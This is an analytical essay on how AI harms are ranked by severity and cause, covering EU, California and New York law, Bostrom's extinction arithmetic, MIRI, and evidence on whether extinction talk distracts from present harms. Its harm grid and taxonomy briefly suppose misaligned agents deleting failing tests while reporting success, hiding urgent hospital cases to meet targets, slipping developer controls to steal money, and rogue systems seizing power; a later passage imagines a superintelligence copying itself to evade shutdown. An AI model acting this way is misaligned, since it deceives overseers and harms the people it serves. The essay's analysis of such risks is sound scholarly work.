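# Serious but recoverable harms from AI, and the comparison of AI misuse with nuclear weapons

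## How AI harms are ranked by severity and sorted by cause

Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) range from a wrong hotel booking to human extinction. Public debate about AI risk tends to focus on extinction, and on a single way it could happen, in which a system escapes its makers' control. Two claims challenge this focus. The first is that a failure humanity would survive and recover from can still be bad enough to justify a good deal of safety work, though people who worry mainly about extinction may dismiss it as a "hiccup". The second is that a capable system can be dangerous without escaping control, because people can direct it to do harm. Those who stress deliberate harm often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Both claims depend on how severe a harm is and what causes it, which are easy to confuse.

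An AI system that operates a regional electricity grid might overload a transmission line on a hot evening because nobody had recorded that the line needed repair. The line burns out, others fail after it, and several million people lose power for a week. Some of them die in the heat, and the losses exceed a billion dollars. The same system could cause an equally deadly and costly blackout if a criminal gang stole an operator's login and ordered the overload to extort money from the utility. Neither blackout would come close to ending humanity, and engineers could restore the grid after either one. But better maintenance records would prevent only the accident.

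### Five steps of severity

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A severe harm may be very unlikely, so severity alone doesn't determine risk. No official body publishes a single severity scale for AI, but the terms used in law, company policy and philosophy fall roughly into five levels of increasing severity: ordinary product harm, serious incident, catastrophe in law, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe.

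Ordinary product harm is the kind that customers, regulators and courts already deal with, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy or a hiring tool marking down women. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), collects earlier lists of such harms, which include hateful output, misinformation, leaked personal data and over-reliance on a model's advice. Each case is usually small, and somebody can correct it or pay for it, but the total can be large. California and New York, whose thresholds are set for more severe harm, count only the damage from a single incident, so a fault that costs a million people two thousand dollars each in separate transactions might never qualify as anything worse than ordinary product harm.

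The EU's AI Act defines the next step, a "serious incident", as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results: a death or serious harm to someone's health; a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission (2025) repeated this list in draft guidance on reporting. Oddly, the blackout may not meet the infrastructure test if the grid comes back after a week, because the disruption must be irreversible, but a single death in the heat would clearly meet the health test.

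European legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change that definition. In the list of definitions, the amending regulation changes the meaning of "safety component" and adds two categories of smaller company. The larger change was to the timetable. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The duties on general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and agents, continued. For those models the Act also defines "systemic risk", which, as quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health, but specifies no number of deaths or sum of money.

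California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk and has applied since 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in one incident. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A committee of the California State Assembly analysed an earlier version of the bill that set the threshold for deaths and serious injuries at more than 100 people.

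New York's original RAISE Act defined "critical harms" as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm briefing *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts California's definition, with its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as lost property. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 only California's threshold is in force. Both states' thresholds could be short-lived, because a draft federal bill would override state AI laws. The bill, reported by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would also place a duty of care on AI firms and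 let the government block unsafe models.

Both states also define a "critical safety incident", which can involve far fewer than fifty casualties. The term covers a loss of control over a frontier model that injures one person, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour) if somebody is hurt as a result. Even if nobody is hurt, it also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, and New York will give them 72 hours.

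The companies have set their own thresholds much higher. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which governs how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, defined "severe harm" in its April 2025 version as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, used "catastrophic risk" to mean "large-scale devastation" that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, and gave nearly the same figures as examples. Both companies revise these documents often. OpenAI's dollar threshold was at least a couple of hundred times the one in California law, so an event could count as a catastrophe under state law and still fall well short of the developer's own threshold.

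No law sets a numerical threshold for a global catastrophe. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković deliberately left the boundary vague, but they wrote that ten thousand deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify, while ten million deaths or $10 trillion in damage would. The company thresholds fall partly within the wide range between those figures.

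An existential catastrophe differs from other catastrophes in kind as well as size. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, including permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Everyday usage is looser. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that people who quote a "p(doom)", their guess at the probability of an AI disaster, may mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The same article gives Elon Musk's estimate as around 20 per cent and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10 to 25 per cent. Readers cannot tell whether these estimates are comparable without knowing which level of severity each man had in mind.

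The same event can be a catastrophe by one standard and minor by another. In 1995 members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, leaving 13 people dead and 5,800 seriously injured, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Had a frontier model given the cult expert-level help, the attack would have exceeded California's threshold a hundred times over. Yet Japan recovered, and the attack hardly matters to someone who counts only extinction. Humanity also recovered from the Black Death, which Hendrycks and colleagues say killed 200 million people, equivalent to four billion today. "Recoverable" therefore covers everything from one burnt-out power line to the worst epidemic in history, and dismissing a harm on that basis sounds sensible for the first but monstrous for the second. The scale cannot settle the moral question of how much extra weight extinction deserves.

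### Four kinds of cause

The two blackouts are equally severe and differ only in cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates such cases first by intention. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can match skilled people across most mental work.) If the user sets out to do harm against the developer's wishes, the case is misuse. If the user has no such aim but the system knowingly does something harmful that its developer did not intend, the case is misalignment. If the user intends no harm and the system does not know it is causing any, the case is a mistake. One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that overloads a power line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The last group, structural risk, is harm that arises from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems,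 and that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

Sorting harms by cause is useful because each cause suggests a different defence. To guard against malicious users, a developer can restrict access and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Those measures don't help if the problem is the model itself. Making the model perfectly obedient doesn't prevent misuse either, because it would also obey malicious users.

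These definitions have two problems. The definition of misuse assumes that the developer means no harm, so it doesn't clearly cover a developer, or a government with its own models, that does. It is simpler to count as misuse any harm that anyone intentionally uses AI to cause. The definition of misalignment requires a system to cause harm "knowingly", but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model knows. Many writers therefore use the term more broadly, for any system that pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. A coding agent that deletes failing tests to report success is misaligned in this sense, but it is still under control because someone can read the log and switch it off. A rogue system is a misaligned one that people can no longer effectively control.

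The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control, so a wrong diagnosis and a rogue AI fall in the same category. Both are unintended, but comparing the danger of rogue systems with the danger of people misusing capable ones requires separating them. Treating misalignment as its own category gives four causes: misuse, misalignment, other malfunction and structural harm.

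Hendrycks and his co-authors had sorted AI risks in a similar way in 2023, with slightly different categories. They list four sources of risk, each with its own type of cause. These are malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Organisational risk is the distinctive category, because it traces accidents to the laboratory as much as to the software. Its hazards include weak safety culture and poor security, and its precedents include Chernobyl and the Challenger shuttle disaster. If thieves steal a model from a careless company and use it to attack a hospital, Hendrycks and his co-authors can attribute the disaster to the company's carelessness, while the DeepMind scheme attributes it first to the thieves. Both descriptions may be true, and cases with two causes come up again in the comparison of rogue systems with human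 misuse.

Some definitions of AI safety leave out whole causes of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others that described the field as concerned with "unintended and harmful behavior" from poorly designed systems. That description covers the accidental blackout but not the gang's. Axios reports that experts worry about people weaponising AI and people losing control of it, which would include the gang's blackout but not the overlooked maintenance record. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever the cause or scale. That seems right as an account of what there is to prevent, though it doesn't establish what to work on first.

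The American statutes combine severity and cause. To meet the definition in SB 53, an incident must cause fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and it must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. If a frontier model runs the grid, the accidental blackout fits none of these. The gang's blackout fits if the criminals gave the model a goal and left it to work unsupervised. If they directed each step themselves, there is a fair argument that human supervision takes the case outside the definition. California's legislators wrote in their findings of catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses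 and malfunctions", but the definition covers only some of each. It also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, however severe the harm.

### Severity against cause

In principle, any of the four causes can lead to any of the five degrees of harm. The examples in the grid are illustrative, and several in the lower rows follow scenarios that Hendrycks and his colleagues discuss. The third row is based only on the size of the loss, because its accidental and structural cases would probably fall outside the state definitions.

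| | Misuse | Misalignment | Other malfunction | Structural harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary product harm | A fraudster uses a chatbot to write an email that empties one savings account | A coding agent deletes failing tests and reports success, and a shop's website breaks | A travel assistant books the wrong week | Landlords adopt similar pricing software and rents in one town creep up |
| Serious incident | A poisoner gets practical help from a model and kills a relative | A hospital agent with a target for waiting times hides urgent cases to meet it, and a patient dies | A diagnostic tool misses a tumour | Clinics cut human checks to match one another's costs, and a patient dies whom a check would have saved |
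| Catastrophe in law, by size | A cult uses expert-level help to release nerve gas in a subway | An agent slips its developer's controls and steals more than $1 billion to pay for computing | A grid controller overloads a faulty line and blacks out a region | Competing utilities all cut their reserves and rely on similar software, and a heatwave brings down the shared grid |
| Global catastrophe | Terrorists release an engineered virus that kills tens of millions | A rogue system cripples power and payment networks on several continents before people regain control | A warning system reports missiles that do not exist, and a nuclear exchange follows | Rival armies hand decisions to ever faster systems, and a skirmish becomes a war that no government chose |
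| Existential catastrophe | A regime uses AI surveillance to make a worldwide tyranny permanent | A rogue system takes power from humanity for good | An automated laboratory releases, by an undetected error, an organism that nobody survives | Firms and states cede one decision after another to AI until people cannot take them back |

An existential catastrophe caused by error alone is the hardest combination of severity and cause to illustrate convincingly. A mistake doesn't resist correction, so it would have to do irreversible damage before anyone noticed it. An attacker or a rogue system could keep doing harm after people first responded.

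A further difficulty with the misuse column is that the poisoner might have managed with a library book instead of AI. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with the tools already available. A model that recites a textbook may provide almost no uplift, even if the textbook is frightening. Legislators in both states included a version of this idea in their definitions, which exclude information from a model if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than such a model. A model can also provide uplift without revealing secrets. Patient help in finding a mistake in a laboratory procedure may be more useful to an attacker than any single fact.

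Dual use means that the same thing has both beneficial and harmful uses. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a 2022 case in which researchers took an AI system for designing medicines, which penalised toxic molecules, and changed it to reward them. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the nerve agent VX. These were only computer designs, and somebody would still have had to make the chemicals, so we can infer little about uplift from the number. But the case shows that a useful system needed only a small change to become dangerous. A developer could not have removed the knowledge of toxicity without spoiling the tool, because it had to recognise toxic molecules to help chemists avoid them.

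## Two opposed priorities: preventing extinction and reducing present harms

The severity scale ranks existential catastrophe as the worst outcome but does not specify how much worse it is than the next level down. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is far worse. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were compressed into a day, civilisation so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Parfit thought that most people see the greater difference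 between peace and the first war. They are right if we count only deaths, since with about eight billion people alive today, the first war would kill 7.9 billion and the second only 80 million more.

People who accept this reasoning tend to give lower priority to any AI failure that humanity would survive. Their critics answer that AI systems are already hurting people, and that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from the victims.

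### The size of the future

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, turned Parfit's comparison into a calculation. Suppose that a billion people at a time can live on Earth for a billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Now suppose that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8. Its expected benefit is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability:

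10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

So the project saves a hundred million lives in expectation. That is ten times as many as a rival project that is certain to prevent a disaster killing ten million people, which would be a global catastrophe by anyone's standard. By this measure, the project to prevent extinction is the better choice, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

Bostrom also gives a less conservative estimate. If future minds run on computers and spread through space, he estimates at least 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He writes that even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That product is 10^20 lives, but his inputs give 10^30, which is ten billion times larger. The error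 doesn't weaken his case, but a conclusion unaffected by an error that large must depend almost entirely on the size of the imagined future.

Bostrom derives from this a rule of thumb he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a guide for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that there are other moral goals.

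Two of Bostrom's earlier remarks show how recoverable disasters look from the perspective of humankind as a whole. *Existential Risks* (2002) listed Chernobyl, both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS, and called even the worst such catastrophes "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he described a disaster that breaks down global civilisation without ending it as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Both passages come close to the attitude that the word "hiccup" suggests, though neither uses the word.

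Both remarks sound worse out of context. In 2002 Bostrom called these events tragic for the people who live through them, and he warned that a risk humanity can endure may still be very serious and unacceptable. In 2009 he immediately added that perhaps we should regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". However, these qualifications concern how we should feel about a massacre, and under maxipok a donor should still spend the money elsewhere.

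Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a graph of world population on which the Spanish flu and the world wars are barely visible. The graph shows only how many people were alive, so it cannot support his 2002 claim that such disasters have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering.

### No second try

A more practical argument for putting extinction first does not depend on estimates of future lives. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that now campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. Engineers normally make a complicated technology safe by letting it fail, studying the failure and trying again. As MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) points out, this works only if someone survives each failure to study it.

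Developers can test a system while it is too weak to overpower anyone, but a weak system may behave well because it has no better option. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether a candidate would abuse power by watching them play a board game when they know they have an audience. The first real test comes when a system could take over, and MIRI expects a failed test to kill everyone. Developers would therefore have to solve many of the problems "on the first critical try". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already written in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

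MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Few experts give estimates that high, but the same document quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has suggested 10 per cent within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50 per cent for the existential threat. These estimates are alarming even without counting the 10^16 people who might live in the future.

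Since 2024 MIRI has aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believes nothing less will prevent extinction. If MIRI is right, work on lesser harms, such as a year a policy specialist spends on labels for deepfakes, takes time that humanity does not have. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, argues that solving the problem of deepfakes, or even of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, would not solve the problem of superintelligence, which needs quite different remedies.

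The companion text concedes that the two priorities overlap somewhat. For example, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", a system for tracking the relevant hardware and shutting down frontier projects on command. This is the most expensive item on the extinction-first agenda, but it would also help in recoverable crises, or what MIRI calls "limited AI mishaps", such as a flood of misinformation from bots during a public health emergency. The case for ignoring lesser failures also depends on the claim that they teach us little about a fatal one. That claim doesn't follow from the premise that a fatal failure happens only once.

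### Objections to the extinction-first view

Bostrom openly counts people who do not exist and who, if the disaster happens, never will. He assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether or not the person exists yet. Many people reject this assumption because they think a death is bad because somebody loses the life they had, whereas nobody loses anything by never being conceived. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the expected number of lives saved by the extinction project falls by a factor of more than a million, to 80, while its rival still saves ten million.

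For positions in between, the choice of estimate matters. Someone who gives each future life a hundredth of the weight of a present one should value the project at a million lives and prefer the rival. With 10^52 future lives, no such discount would change the conclusion. A defender of Bostrom can therefore accept a steep discount, but only by relying on the most speculative estimate of the future. I think the better reply is to leave future people out of the calculation. A 10 per cent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths among people already alive. Arguments of that kind can also justify spending on disasters that humanity would survive.

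Another difficulty is how to weigh very small probabilities. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares the case for prioritising extinction with Pascal's wager, the argument that hell is so bad that we should believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. The essay notes that if a harm is infinite, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else. Yet governments spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid impact that could end humanity, because it is improbable and other problems are pressing.

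Bostrom's numbers are finite, so the comparison doesn't quite fit, but a huge finite number causes nearly the same trouble because nobody can measure a change of 10^-8 in the chance of extinction. A safety project might lower the risk by that much, or raise it by the same amount, for instance by helping a reckless company sell its product sooner. If it raised the risk, the well-meant project would be equivalent, by this calculation, to a hundred million deaths, and no one could tell whether it had raised or lowered it.

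Defenders reply, first, that the risk isn't tiny. Bostrom reported in 2013 that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century, from all sources, at 10 to 20 per cent, and MIRI's estimate for AI alone is far higher. These figures answer the comparison with asteroids, but they don't help anyone measure what a particular project achieves. Second, defenders argue that confident dismissals may rest on faulty analysis. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster would be one in a hundred. The possible mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason to distrust very low figures, though arguments for near-certain doom can also contain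 mistakes.

Richards and his co-authors also suggest that people who really believed AI might plausibly cause extinction would want to stop all AI research and outlaw the chips. They expected that most researchers would not want this, and inferred that most don't really accept the wager. MIRI does want this, or something very close to it. The argument is more awkward for an executive who signs a statement about extinction and then goes back to building the technology.

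Finally, Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover. Bostrom partly supports this in *The Future of Humanity*, where he found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that would leave survivors permanently unable to rebuild civilisation. But he also observed that every historical collapse has been local, with other societies left to carry on, so there is no record of recovery from a global one. In 2002 he had been less sure, writing that after an all-out nuclear war, people living in stone-age conditions might or might not be harder to wipe out than other animals.

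If recovery is in doubt, Bostrom's own arithmetic counts against calling a worldwide collapse a small misstep. If such a collapse had just a 1 per cent chance of never ending, the expected loss would include 1 per cent of 10^16 lives, or 10^14, which is more than ten thousand times the number of people alive. Preventing collapses would then be one of the main ways of protecting the long-term future. Bostrom comes near this conclusion when he writes that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on existential risk, for better or worse, than through the lives directly saved. The argument gives little reason to prioritise preventing a regional blackout, which does not threaten anyone's long-term future unless smaller harms accumulate into something larger.

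### The case for putting present harms first

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics objected within days. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on the harms of large models, called the extinction story a diversion by the same people who had invested in AI companies. Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic of the industry, dismissed the idea as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased systems, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the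 flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that the focus on existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

One serious argument for prioritizing present harms is that they have already been documented, so no one has to guess at their probability. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) describes two cases. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud on the basis of risk profiles made with AI, and its demands for repayment pushed them into poverty. An American health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of need, and it discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. The victims of such harms can be identified, and a government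 that wants to repair the damage knows roughly where to start.

The critics add that such people already get too little attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The gap may be wider outside rich countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises trying to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example is online misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem before large language models existed. A committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears of human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate threats, such as cyberattacks and child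 abuse material.

Certainty counts for a lot when we compare two harms of similar size. A proven injury is worth more effort than a conjectured one, and a campaigner can check whether the remedy worked. But it would be odd to care less about victims merely because we can't name them in advance, since almost all public health work protects people nobody can identify. The label "present" is also a little misleading. Häggström (2024) observes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that many experts expect the decisive advances in AI within years, so "long-term" is a poor name for the other side's concern. The two sides disagree more about what counts as good evidence than about when the harms will occur.

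Richards and his colleagues give the most developed argument that preventing extinction can wait. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is possible, and ask what it would need to kill everyone. It would need either control of weapons of mass destruction or a fully automated economy to replace the people who now mine the metals, make the chips and run the power stations. At each of these steps, people could notice the danger and stop. They also think that dealing with present problems, such as scammers who use AI to manipulate their victims, would make the later steps harder. They don't want research on extinction to end, but they don't think it should be a global priority.

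Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would stop a superintelligence. It could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and break into military networks, and it might copy itself widely before anyone tried to switch it off. They see more promise in the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, but this requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in March 2023.

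Part of this reply is too easy because it follows from a definition. If "superintelligence" means a system that far exceeds humans at nearly everything, then it is better than we are at persuasion and hacking, but the definition doesn't settle how much persuasion and hacking can achieve in a world where factories are slow. The point about cooperation seems to me a stronger argument than anything about hidden copies, because checkpoints don't protect anyone if the people running them are in a race.

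### Whether both can have priority

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who helped to draft the extinction statement and gather signatures, replied to the critics that the two kinds of harm have common roots. One is that developers don't know how to make a system reliably do what they intend. The health algorithm used a poor substitute for its designers' goal, and a far more capable system could do the same with far worse results. The other is competition without much accountability, which leads organisations to deploy systems before checking them properly. Brauner and Chan propose four remedies they think would help with both: public oversight of the computing power and data used for AI, independent audits, meaningful human control over critical decisions, and a shift of spending from making systems smarter to making them safer.

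An auditor with access to a laboratory's models could check them for both racial bias and signs of deception. But Brauner and Chan admit that the two priorities sometimes require different work, and some measures that serve one priority do conflict with the other. Richards and colleagues point out that a ban on releasing powerful models openly, which might help prevent a system from escaping human control, could also hinder transparency and strengthen monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues mention removing bias from training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. A regulator with one budget would have to choose between such work and reducing extinction risk.

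Experts are less neatly divided between these two priorities than the public debate suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts picked, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 per cent chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. Next were concentration of power (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 per cent each). Much of this concern is about harms that would be far worse than a biased algorithm but that humanity would probably survive.

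### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms is a factual question, and the critics could be wrong about it even if they are right about everything else. Häggström points out that if society has a fixed amount of attention for the dangers of AI, more for extinction means less for bias, but if warnings about extinction make people worry about AI in general, bias may get more attention too. He also found the complaints surprisingly one-sided. People working on extinction seldom ask people working on present harms to be quiet, although some, including Hinton, rank bias as the less serious threat.

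Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on individuals in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

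The table gives the change in average ratings that Hoes and Gilardi found after people read the existential headlines. The P-value is in brackets, adjusted for testing many hypotheses at once. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, scale 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
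| The same, scale 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, scale 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, scale 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Impact of immediate harms, scale 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, scale 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm, and in the first study they also raised concern about immediate harm, the opposite of distraction. The only result that favours the critics came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The larger third study didn't repeat it. From that study's unadjusted P-value of 0.45, we estimate that the 95 per cent range for the effect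 runs roughly from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. This excludes a fall as large as the second study's, but not a small one.

Participants in every group of the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This fits campaigners' experience. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on AI ethics. So there is decent evidence that concern about one kind of harm doesn't simply displace concern about the other.

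Crowding out is harder to test for in institutions. Häggström and Swoboda et al. both draw on an analysis from December 2023 that looked for it in five places after interest in extinction surged that spring. In policy, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Britain's AI Safety Summit was a partial exception, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects connected with extinction. Google searches for the leading critics and their organisations held steady or rose. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had little effect on most of these searches, though it may have moderately reduced those for copyright and moderately increased those for the Algorithmic Justice League.

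The critics also gained followers on Twitter faster than before. Large foundations continued to fund their organisations, and in November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. The fifth strand was a comparison with environmentalism, where concern about the distant effects of climate change has not obviously stopped rich countries from reducing air pollution. This comparison is weak, because the air might have become even cleaner if nobody had raised climate change.

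The same problem affects the other four strands. ChatGPT had made everyone more interested in AI, so attention to bias could have grown in 2023 even if extinction talk was holding it back. Grants can take many months to approve, so some of that year's money may reflect decisions from before the surge. In January 2025, Swoboda and his co-authors could cite California Governor Gavin Newsom's decisions to sign bills on deepfakes and veto one on catastrophic risk as a sign that politicians still put present harms first. California has since enacted SB 53, which is about catastrophic risk. That doesn't show that anything else lost out, but it means the veto is no longer strong evidence of politicians' priorities.

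The experiments cannot fill this gap because they measured what individuals thought shortly after reading some headlines, and a person can worry about two things at once. But a legislature has a limited number of days in session, and a foundation that spends a dollar on one project can't spend it on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes the same distinction, saying that the work of Hoes and Gilardi is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. To find out, researchers would have to trace decisions, such as the grants a foundation turned down and the bills a committee dropped for lack of time, and check whether work on extinction took their place.

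## The case that recoverable failures are reason enough for safety work

Neither side in the dispute over attention has much to say about an AI failure that kills ten thousand people and from which the world then recovers. It would hardly register with someone who counts only extinction, and since nothing of the kind has happened yet, it isn't among the documented harms that the critics want to put first. An argument for preventing such failures needs four premises:

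1. Some AI failures that humanity would survive could kill many people or destroy a great deal of property, and the chance of this is not negligible.
2. Some safety work would reduce the expected loss from these failures by more than the work costs.
3. Companies, courts and existing regulators would not bring about enough of this work on their own.
4. Governments should pay for or require measures whose benefits exceed their costs when nobody else will provide them.

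If all four premises hold, governments should pay for or require more AI safety work, whatever the chance of extinction. Safety work here means testing models before release, monitoring them in use, protecting them from theft and finding out how to make them reliably do what their developers intend. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The second premise compares the cost of the work with the reduction in expected loss, not the total. A $600 million programme that cuts a $1 billion expected loss by a tenth saves only $100 million, so it isn't worth funding even though it costs less than the total expected loss.

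People who doubt that AI will kill everyone often hear that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies a lot of spending. If we value each of eight billion lives at $10 million, humanity is worth $80 quadrillion, and lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $80 billion. This calculation leaves out future lives, but it still depends entirely on extinction, so it gives no reason to act to anyone who puts the chance at zero. The four premises, by contrast, could all be true even if extinction were impossible.

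### What governments already pay to save a life

Governments apply something like the fourth premise to roads and clean air. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They object to the argument from future lives because a government that accepted it would have to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not tolerate. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending than governments now undertake.

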